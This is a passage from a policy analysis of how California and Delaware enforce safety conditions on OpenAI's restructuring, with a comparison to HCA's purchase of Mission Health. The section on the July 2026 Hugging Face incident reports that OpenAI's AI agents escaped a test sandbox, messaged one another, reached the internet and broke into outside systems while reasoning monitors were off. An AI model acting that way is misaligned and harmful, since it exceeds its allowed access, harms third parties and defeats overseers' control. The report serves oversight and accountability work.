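Under clauses 24 and 27, disputes go to the San Francisco court and neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement has no expiry date, which favours the state because OpenAI, unlike a company under a ten-year decree, cannot wait for it to run out.

Under clauses 22 and 28, California's decision not to object to the restructuring relies on OpenAI's statements being accurate and complete. If OpenAI had withheld an important fact, the state could argue that its promise not to object no longer applied, but the restructuring would be hard to undo by then.

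### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on 28 October, one day after the date on California's memorandum. Most of its terms match California's. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found Delaware equivalents for the mission-only rule, the SSC's powers, the second nonprofit-only director, the annual report, the meetings and the 21-day notice. Only California got OpenAI to promise to keep both headquarters in the state and to notify it before moving either one. Those terms protect jobs and tax revenue but do little for safety beyond keeping OpenAI close to one of its regulators.

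The two documents differ more in form. OpenAI signed California's memorandum, while Delaware's document is a statement by the attorney general that she will not object, with OpenAI's commitments as conditions. Whitmer believed either state could sue if OpenAI broke the terms. California's case looks simpler because it has a signed agreement and a court that both sides have accepted. Delaware may be better suited to a dispute about how directors behaved, because both OpenAI boards owe their duties under Delaware law and the state's Court of Chancery specialises in such cases.

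### Five questions for clauses 8, 11 and 12

The questions used earlier to test any condition give quite different answers for three of California's safety clauses.

| | Clause 8: directors consider only the mission on safety | Clause 11: the SSC can halt a release | Clause 12: OpenAI continues measures to reduce risks to teens and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | The required wording is. A director's real reasons are hard to prove. | The power is, but the SSC need not use it. | No. Almost any measure would do. |
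| Who sees a breach? | Mainly people in the boardroom | SSC members and company staff | Users and parents, once someone is hurt |
| Who can sue? | Both attorneys general; large shareholders, over directors' duties | Both attorneys general | Both attorneys general; injured users only under other laws |
| What does a breach cost? | No fixed sum. A judge might order a new decision. | No fixed sum. A judge could block a release or restore the SSC's power. | No fixed sum. A judge would have to work out what to order. |
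| When does the duty end? | No date. Deleting the rule needs the nonprofit's approval and would breach the memorandum. | No date. The state gets notice of material changes. | No date |

Suppose OpenAI's tests show that a new model is good at hacking, but not quite enough to cross the company's threshold. A rival has just released a similar model. The SSC discusses the results for an hour and approves the release, and criminals later use the model to attack a hospital.

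OpenAI has probably complied with clause 11, because the committee kept its power to say no, and with clause 12, if it took some other measures to reduce risk. California's best chance is under clause 8, but it would have to show that the directors considered the rival's launch or the lost revenue. The minutes are unlikely to record that, so the case would depend on private messages or a witness. The memorandum doesn't require written records of the SSC's reasoning at the time of each important decision. Not For Private Gain called on the attorneys general to require such records, which would make the case much easier to prove.

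If the SSC refused to allow a release and the PBC released the model anyway, the breach would be clear, the committee would know about it immediately, and a judge would have a specific act to forbid. The conditions therefore work best when the committee and the company disagree. They offer much less protection if the committee is too deferential or too poorly informed to object.

### Routes to court

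A lawsuit is the most direct way to enforce the agreement, but it is useful mainly against breaches of definite terms, such as a missing report or a director who has not left the PBC's board as required.

Charity law reaches further, because the nonprofit's directors owe duties of loyalty and care to its mission. Either attorney general could sue them for keeping PBC directors who undermined that mission, or for letting OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This power existed before the October deal, and California expressly reserved its rights. But it is harder to use, because courts tend to defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. When the nonprofit managed the whole business, the attorneys general could in principle question almost any decision, but now they can mainly question how the nonprofit uses its remaining powers.

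Shareholders can also try to enforce the duties of the PBC's directors through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. Whitmer thought the mission-only rule in the certificate would make a suit over neglected safety more likely to succeed, although he knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's mission this way. The shareholders suing would need to hold at least 2% of the shares, worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, the threshold falls to 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is lower, so a fairly small investor could sue over safety. The Foundation already holds far more than 2%, but most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be suing themselves.

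### Critics, the states and OpenAI

Not For Private Gain judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It considered the SSC's approval right the most important gain. The main losses were the profit caps, the nonprofit's general control of the business and its exclusive right to govern AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Now the PBC can sell AGI like any other product, subject to the SSC's approval on safety. The campaign also worried that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, because the warrant pays out only if the company grows enormously within 15 years.

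Other critics thought the states should have refused altogether. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged them to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had in practice operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Obsolete argued that the law allowed the restructuring only if it would advance the mission better than the existing structure, and that the attorneys general, both elected, had the power to block it and chose not to. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving California, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

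Bonta responded in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation" and said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Neither statement really answers Obsolete's legal objection, because a deal can be much better than the company's first offer and still be worse for the charity than no deal.

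The states' case is stronger if the old structure was already failing. A listener to the podcast argued that the nonprofit had not really had full control for years, and that narrower powers might restrain OpenAI more if the attorneys general actively monitored them. Whitmer called this a reasonable view. Not For Private Gain also acknowledged that regular meetings and specific terms could produce more oversight in practice, even though the states had less formal authority than before.

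OpenAI argued that it needed a simpler structure to raise money. According to Obsolete, it told Bonta that many potential investors had declined because of the nonprofit's role. Whitmer doubted this, since the company had been raising huge sums anyway. OpenAI also defends the overlapping boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Shared directors can act quickly when they are worried about a model, because they do not have to persuade a separate board. But they are poorly placed to question a launch as directors of the nonprofit when they have just backed it as directors of the PBC.

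## The first year of the OpenAI conditions

Nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. California sued OpenAI four months later. The complaint's lead claims rest on general state law, so California could have brought them without having negotiated any conditions. OpenAI complied with several of the conditions during the year, but mainly those that required little of it.

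### Compliance with the memorandum

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 main conditions. It rated five as met. It presumed another eight were met, mostly because it found no public sign of a breach. It rated three as possibly broken, one as partly met and one as uncertain. The other two were not yet due.

The five clear passes were for keeping both headquarters in California, leaving the nonprofit in control through its Class N shares, keeping the mission unchanged, publishing OpenAI's charter, and leaving the SSC able to halt releases. None of these required OpenAI to do anything new. The eight presumed passes include the contract that gives the SSC its approval right and the regular meetings with the attorney general's office. California should know whether OpenAI kept these terms, because it is entitled to a copy of the contract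 and takes part in the meetings, but outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI met one of the outstanding deadlines on 9 September, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published for the first anniversary, called this the bare minimum, done at the last minute. That seems a little harsh, since the deadline was about seven weeks away and OpenAI could have complied without appointing anyone who knew about AI safety. On a strict reading, clause 14 requires a "current" director to be someone who was already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California is unlikely to complain, because appointing him probably does more for independent oversight than taking an existing director off the PBC's board.

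Christiano's appointment only slightly reduced the overlap between the boards. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026, so nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the PBC's board after Christiano joined. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten who served before Christiano joined. Under clause 15, the PBC's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's judgement, so the board can probably still claim an independent majority.

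Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed further conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Clause 16 requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not published its policy's details, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone broke it.

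The PBC must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. It had not published one by early September, and Not For Private Gain expected the first around the anniversary in late October. The memorandum requires the report only "at least annually", so OpenAI could argue about the exact due date, but not for long. Clause 17 does not require it, but the campaign asked OpenAI to explain in the report what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the SSC has used its powers, and what staff and money the committee has.

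### The SSC's two delays

The best public evidence that the SSC affects what OpenAI does comes from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's case in May 2026. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

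These delays show that the committee does more than approve whatever the company brings to it. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, for how long, or why. One or both delays may have come before the memorandum, because the SSC already had the power to halt releases in 2024, before the restructuring. And because the company accepted the requests, the delays do not show what would happen if it refused.

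It is also unclear who does the committee's work between meetings. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found several hires for grantmaking and operations but no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can halt a release.

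*OpenAI Report Card* treats the lack of staff as a possible breach by the nonprofit. Clause 13 gives critics less support, because it requires the PBC to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what those are. If the board has never decided that the SSC needs its own engineers, it would be hard to show that the PBC broke the clause by not providing any. The nonprofit's directors might still have failed in their duty of care, but that would be a harder case to bring.

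### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

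OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June, employees traced suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

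All of these decisions concerned safety and security, and Not For Private Gain argues that they raise doubts about whether OpenAI followed the mission-only rule in clause 8. But the rule binds the PBC's directors, and employees made the known decisions. To prove a breach, California would have to show that directors knew about the problem and let commercial interests influence their response, or perhaps that they had set staff priorities that put growth ahead of safety.

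It is unknown whether the SSC had any part in these decisions. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The SSC's remit covers "model development and deployment", which should include testing. But its clearest power is to halt a release, and at least one of the models involved had not reached that stage. If the committee mainly reviews models shortly before launch, its review would have come too late to prevent the attack.

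The memorandum did not specifically require OpenAI to report the incident to California. Neither did the state's AI safety law, SB 53, which covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains.

### From letters to a lawsuit

States that had never negotiated conditions with OpenAI were already taking action before the incident. On 1 June, Florida sued the company and Altman over harm from ChatGPT, alleging product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). By mid-June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating how OpenAI handled user safety, data and child protection, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026).

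Iowa led the first joint response to the hacking. On 3 August its attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. He served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware had also served a subpoena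 by 2 November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI had promised California and Delaware regular meetings and "timely information about its operations", which was supposed to give them an advantage over the other states. The meetings may have helped Bonta's office follow events early on, but when the office wanted documents, it used a subpoena, as Alabama had done without any agreement.

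### California's allegations

California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November in the San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that would hear a dispute over the memorandum. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

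The state also alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control, since an agent that briefly reached an outside website and an agent that stole passwords might each count once.

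The state also alleges that OpenAI refused during the investigation to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, OpenAI was not forthcoming with damaging information, despite the promise of timely information in clause 18. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

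### Why the state might prefer general law

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute. It does not list breach of the California Attorney General's memorandum as a claim, and the opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum. Bonta gave up nothing by suing this way, because clauses 23 and 28 of the memorandum preserve the state's rights in other litigation.

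Penalties are one likely reason for the choice. The memorandum sets none, but the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the unfair competition law, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. If it counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe $88 million. Counting every customer who received a misleading assurance about safety could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants an injunction and wants OpenAI to give up money it made through unlawful practices.

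The state would also have had trouble finding a clause that OpenAI clearly broke. The SSC kept its power to halt releases, so OpenAI appears to have complied with clause 11. Proving a breach of clause 8 would require evidence of what directors were thinking. Clause 12 covers risks to "teens and others", which presumably includes Hugging Face, but it only required OpenAI to continue taking "measures". Under the unfair competition law, the state can instead compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what it did.

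This makes OpenAI's voluntary promises useful as evidence. Headwaters Wire reported that California accuses the company of failing to run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can revise that framework at any time, but doing so would not change what it told customers before July.

General law also applies to more defendants than the memorandum does. Only the nonprofit signed the memorandum, but the suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. A ruling that careless testing breaks the unfair competition law would give California a precedent to use against Anthropic, Google or Meta, which have no comparable agreement with the state.

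The nuisance claim is riskier. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets, and a court can order the person responsible to end it. The known attacks hit particular organisations, but California argues that a future loss of control could put at risk any product or service that uses a computer or the internet. A judge would have to decide whether a danger that broad and uncertain is already a nuisance, a question that a contract claim would have avoided.

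### OpenAI's response and reforms

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI took the problem seriously and would continue to share information with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

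The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside systems. But Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's incident was the most serious. The other two companies' incidents resulted from test environments that an outside supplier had misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated the company's own containment and coordinated with one another. OpenAI had also noticed part of the problem early and failed to fix it properly.

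OpenAI began changing its practices before California opened its formal investigation. On 18 August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, a step also reported in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It had decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability, so it paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

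This was partly a success for the Preparedness Framework, because a risk category that OpenAI had defined in advance helped trigger a costly pause. But OpenAI had promised to specify safeguards for critical models before it built one, and had not done so. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising them for Astra. The framework was supposed to be reviewed every year, yet OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. It also did not mention the SSC's power to overrule its thresholds.

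OpenAI announced a second pause, this one in the training of its most capable models, on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, the day after Bonta served his subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. OpenAI listed protections for Astra that include isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model weights, and additional monitoring. The company also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to call for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, as *OpenAI Report Card* noted.

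The protections for Astra are more concrete than the memorandum's safety clauses. An inspector could check whether a test environment had a route to the internet much more easily than whether a director had thought about profit. The protections also apply during training, which is when the Hugging Face incident began. But they are voluntary, and OpenAI could relax them as it relaxed its release rules in 2025. California could try to prevent that by asking for the same measures in an injunction or a settlement, which would give the state the technical conditions it did not obtain when it approved the restructuring.

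### What Musk's lawsuit could enforce

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, had been trying to stop the restructuring since before the two states approved it. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* explains one of his claims, that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donated assets for their stated purpose. Attorneys general normally enforce such duties, so Musk wanted the states' support. Delaware filed a brief in the case as an outside party. California declined to join the suit in April 2025 because it doubted that doing so served the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *California Declines to Back Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2025). It refused to reconsider in June, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

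Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explained in *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* that a judge who thought an attorney general was declining to act for political reasons could appoint someone else to represent the public's interest. The October 2025 agreements made it much harder to argue that this had happened, because both attorneys general had investigated and obtained concessions. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that they "cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

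Toberoff was right that the deal did not end Musk's case. The memorandum binds only California and the nonprofit, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. But the trial did not undo the restructuring. In September the nonprofit still controlled the PBC through its Class N shares, and in November California sued the PBC as the company responsible for the models.

A private party can bring a claim based on its own rights, such as a donor's claim about how a charity used a gift. It almost certainly cannot sue to make OpenAI appoint a director, publish an annual report or give the SSC more staff, because it is not a party to the memorandum. Musk's lawsuit did, however, make public Kolter's account of the two delays, Taylor's description of the nonprofit and the documents on Cerebras. The meetings required by the memorandum have produced nothing that the public can read.

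### The planned share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The IPO should not by itself end any of the conditions. The nonprofit can keep its Class N shares, which let it appoint the PBC's directors, no matter how many ordinary shares the public buys. An IPO that did not change those rights would apparently not trigger the 21-day notice to California.

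Selling new shares does reduce the nonprofit's ordinary stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. If investors received only new shares in return, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, Not For Private Gain estimates. Removing a PBC director against the nonprofit's wishes would then take about 86% of the votes it doesn't hold, compared with 90% when the restructuring closed. Removal would still be very difficult, and the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

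The SSC's position is less certain, because its approval right depends on a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. Directors who sit on both boards could agree to weaken that right if the company's bankers thought it worried investors. California would receive the amendment but could not veto it, though it could sue if OpenAI no longer gave the committee an "effective approval right". Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's rights will survive the IPO. The IPO might at least make the terms of those rights public, since US securities rules generally require companies to file important contracts with their registration documents.

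In May 2026 a coalition including Economic Security California called on Bonta to revisit the memorandum before any IPO, according to the Economic Security Project. He cannot rewrite it without OpenAI's consent. But OpenAI would have to describe California's suit to prospective investors and would probably prefer to settle before asking them for money. That gives Bonta back some of the leverage he had while OpenAI was waiting for his decision on the restructuring.

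## The sale of Mission Health to HCA: conditions on a nonprofit hospital

The OpenAI conditions are little more than a year old, too recent to show how such terms work over time. Conditions on hospital sales have a longer record. The closest match is Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system in western North Carolina that the for-profit company HCA bought in 2019, after the state's attorney general negotiated a long list of promises.

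### The sale and its terms

Mission Health had operated as a charity for well over a century. It ran Mission Hospital in Asheville, the largest in the region, and five smaller hospitals. Its finances were sound, but its board doubted the long-term prospects of an independent system and decided to sell while Mission was strong, according to *Lessons Learned from HCA's Purchase of Mission Hospital* (2025), a Wake Forest University study. HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, bought the system for about $1.5 billion.

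The attorney general, Josh Stein, had limited power over the sale. Under North Carolina law, a charity must give the attorney general 30 days' notice before it sells most of its property, and the office can take another 30 days to review the deal. Stein's office used that time to renegotiate parts of the purchase agreement. Its letter of non-objection, *Proposed asset transfer by Mission Health System, Inc* (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2019), then made the new terms a condition of the office's consent.

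HCA's main promises ran for very different periods:

| Promise | Term | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Keep listed services at Mission Hospital | 10 years, then with a wider exception for staff shortages | In court over emergency and cancer care |
| Keep listed services at the five smaller hospitals | 10 years (5 in the first draft) | Talks settled a concern about surgery at one hospital |
| Keep an improved charity care policy | 10 years, then a minimum standard | HCA changed the policy after the monitor objected |
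| Take part in Medicare and Medicaid | 10 years | The monitor found potential breaches in three annual reviews |
| Build a 120-bed psychiatric hospital and replace a small general hospital | 5 years from permits | Both complete by November 2023 |
| Spend $232 million on buildings and equipment | 5 years | Complete in 2022 |
| Keep long-term acute care at one Asheville site | 2 years | Expired in January 2021; the unit later closed |
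| Keep certain community programmes | 1 year | Expired in January 2020 |

Stein's office also won the right to enforce the key promises, and to do so in state court instead of private arbitration. It narrowed the emergencies that would excuse HCA from keeping them, and made HCA list the protected services at the smaller hospitals in more detail. But it left the clause on services at Mission Hospital as the two sides had drafted it, and the state's lawsuit later centred on that clause.

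### Dogwood and the monitor

The proceeds went to a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust, which makes grants to improve health in the region. Dogwood can also enforce HCA's promises, and it chooses and pays the independent monitor, though HCA and the attorney general must both approve the choice. The attorney general can sue only on Dogwood's behalf, and only after giving it notice and 40 days to act. The conditions barred HCA employees, and anyone with a material business relationship with HCA, from Dogwood's board.

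HCA can drop a protected service at Mission Hospital if an advisory board agrees. HCA appoints four of the board's members and Dogwood appoints the other four, and a majority of each group must approve. Affiliated Monitors' *Monitoring Report For Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024) cites 2023 minutes of a 43-minute meeting at which the board received and approved HCA's annual reports. HCA never asked the board for permission to discontinue a service because it maintained that it had not discontinued any.

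Carolina Public Press reported that the first monitor, Gibbins Advisors, found HCA compliant every year, although it raised two potential problems that the parties resolved in 2020. HCA's lawyers later cited those findings in its defence, according to The Source on Healthcare's *North Carolina Attorney General Files Suit Against HCA*. Meanwhile, patients and staff were complaining about the hospital, and the attorney general's office had received more than 500 complaints by the time Stein announced the suit. Gibbins may still have caught every problem that it thought the agreement covered. For example, a monitor that checks only whether the emergency department is open will report compliance even if patients wait many hours for care.

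### Complaints, inspections and the lawsuit

Stein sued HCA on 14 December 2023, alleging that it had cut emergency and cancer care at Mission Hospital so severely that it had broken its promise to keep them. Doctors were treating patients in the waiting room, and the cancer centre no longer employed any medical oncologists. Emergency patients waited an average of 236 minutes, compared with 175 statewide and 161 nationally, according to WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024). Buncombe County said the waits had at times left it without an available ambulance, but the court refused to let it join the case.

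Five days after Stein sued, state health inspectors reported two findings of "immediate jeopardy", meaning that a hospital's failures threaten patients with serious harm or death. A federal report found that poor care had endangered 14 patients between 2022 and 2023, four of whom died, according to Asheville Watchdog's *Mission Health appeals state's awarding of 26 acute care beds*. The hospital remained under an immediate jeopardy finding until mid-2024, and by January 2026 it had received four such findings in five years, according to Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*.

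These inspections were unrelated to the sale. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the two public insurance programmes, can stop paying a hospital that remains unsafe. Few hospitals could survive losing those payments, and Mission corrected the problems behind the 2023 and 2025 findings. The purchase agreement contains no comparable threat. Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told Carolina Public Press that the only remedy under the agreement is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. HCA would owe no fine for the years it fell short, so a long lawsuit would cost it little beyond lawyers' fees.

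### What HCA had promised not to discontinue

HCA responded that the agreement was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", according to Jones in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*. Under the agreement, HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" the listed services for ten years. HCA argues that it would break this promise only by eliminating a service completely. Jeff Jackson, who succeeded Stein as attorney general, argues that HCA must keep each service at or above its level before the sale, and that a service too poor for patients to use has in effect ended.

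The negotiators had foreseen this problem. In August 2018 Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted the contract to describe services "generally consistent with" those the hospital already offered. HCA did not want vague duties that might lead to disputes, so Paulus accepted a literal list, writing that he was trusting HCA to continue obvious services not on it. HCA now cites his emails as proof that the list set no level of service, while the state cites them as proof that everyone expected the hospital to carry on as before.

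During the 2018–19 review, Jennifer Harrod, the state lawyer who later signed the non-objection letter, warned colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain current services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she wrote, referring to the purchase agreement. The state now says she meant the hospital's services as a whole, rather than those on the list. Even so, the time to settle the point was before closing, when HCA still needed the letter.

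Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled on these arguments in July 2026, in the N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). She found both readings of "shall not discontinue" reasonable and left the choice between them for trial. But she held that "provision" means HCA must actually make the services available to patients. HCA had argued that a hospital provides a service by supplying the building, equipment and staff, and that independent doctors decide whether to use them.

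The claims about emergency and cancer care show how much a few extra words can matter. The contract requires emergency and trauma services "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program". A Level II centre must meet criteria published by the American College of Surgeons, including a limit of two intensive-care patients per nurse. The state could therefore compare that limit with nurses' testimony that they often had three patients each. Mission's chief nursing officer at the time said that intensive care exceeded the limit fewer than four times a month. Earp replied that a fact-finder could still decide that some 48 lapses a year were not "generally consistent" with the standard.

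The entry for cancer care lists treatments such as surgery and chemotherapy but sets no standard for them. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. Despite this drop, Earp could not rule that HCA had discontinued the service without first knowing what "discontinue" meant. The entry may not cover complex blood cancers, because the negotiators removed the word "hematology" from an earlier draft. HCA points out that it has treated at least four patients with these cancers since 2023.

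Enforcing a benchmark still requires evidence of a breach. Trauma centres must have an ear, nose and throat surgeon available at all times, and the state alleged that Mission had failed to do so. This was probably the most specific duty in the case, but the state lost the claim before trial because it had identified no evidence of gaps in coverage in 2023.

After the ruling the case still had no trial date, according to The McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. HCA had already questioned whether the attorney general gave Dogwood proper notice before suing, and in October it disputed the state's authority to enforce the agreement, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026). The ten-year period ends in January 2029, so the state could win at trial and have little time left to benefit. After that date HCA must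 still provide the services, but it can stop one if the hospital lacks the qualified doctors or other clinical staff to run it. A lack of such staff is already much of what has gone wrong with cancer care.

### A more demanding monitor

Dogwood replaced Gibbins with Affiliated Monitors in April 2024 and expanded the monitor's role to include public meetings and closer contact with the attorney general's office. The new monitor struggled to get information from HCA. HCA took from 5 March to 24 May to answer the first request, and marked every page "For Discussion Purposes Only – Subject to Change" until the monitor questioned the label. It arranged only one of the staff interviews the monitor wanted. In 2026 the lead monitor, Gerald Coyne, said HCA had declined to produce some records, while HCA said it had supplied everything (Clifford, 2026).

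Affiliated Monitors' first report nevertheless found potential non-compliance in emergency and cancer care, and its later reports repeated the finding. The word "potential" comes from the contract. The monitor reports to Dogwood, Dogwood consults the attorney general and notifies HCA, and the two sides then discuss the finding. Only a court can rule that HCA breached the contract.

This process has worked on narrower points. HCA rewrote its charity care policy to prohibit liens on patients, and it extended its commitment to surgery at Highlands-Cashiers Hospital after discussions with Dogwood and the attorney general's office. It has not worked where HCA disagrees about what it promised. According to 828newsNOW, a rehabilitation programme for injured workers treated no one after 1 April 2025. HCA said the programme still existed because it could resume if employers signed new contracts. Affiliated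 Monitors called it "functionally discontinued" after nine months without a patient.

Another promise, to keep Mission in good standing with Medicare and Medicaid, was easier for the monitor to assess because it could rely on federal inspectors' judgment of the quality of care instead of making its own. Their immediate-jeopardy findings were enough for the monitor to conclude that the hospital had not been in good standing throughout 2025.

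### Hospital conditions in California

North Carolina's reliance on a foundation is unusual. According to Mountain Xpress, Coyne told reporters that in many states the health department or the attorney general enforces hospital conditions directly. In California, one of those states, the Corporations Code requires a nonprofit hospital to obtain the attorney general's written consent before selling to a for-profit buyer. The attorney general can attach conditions, hire experts to monitor them, and recover the cost from the parties. The conditions commonly last five or ten years and require the new owner to report its compliance annually.

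Those powers are stronger than Stein's, but they did not protect six California hospitals run by the Daughters of Charity, a Catholic order. In 2015 Attorney General Kamala Harris approved their sale to Prime Healthcare on conditions, many of them lasting ten years, and Prime withdrew because it considered them too burdensome. Harris then approved a deal with an investment firm, again with conditions. The hospitals' operator, renamed Verity, filed for bankruptcy in 2018. A bankruptcy judge allowed Santa Clara County to buy two of the hospitals free of the conditions, over the state's objection, and St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles closed in January 2020.

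HCA could afford to keep its promises but disputes what it promised. Verity ran out of money, a problem that better wording would not have fixed. A regulator that sets costly terms therefore also has to consider whether the company will be able to pay for them in year eight.

### From hospitals to AI developers

HCA built what it had agreed to build, and by 2024 it had completed about eight of the 15 promises that Affiliated Monitors treated as the main ones. Most of those eight were construction projects, fixed sums of money or short-term duties. An AI developer would probably be just as reliable about opening a safety laboratory or spending a stated amount on research. But the disputes at Mission are about how well HCA runs a service over many years, and a regulator mostly wants that kind of long-term performance from an AI developer.

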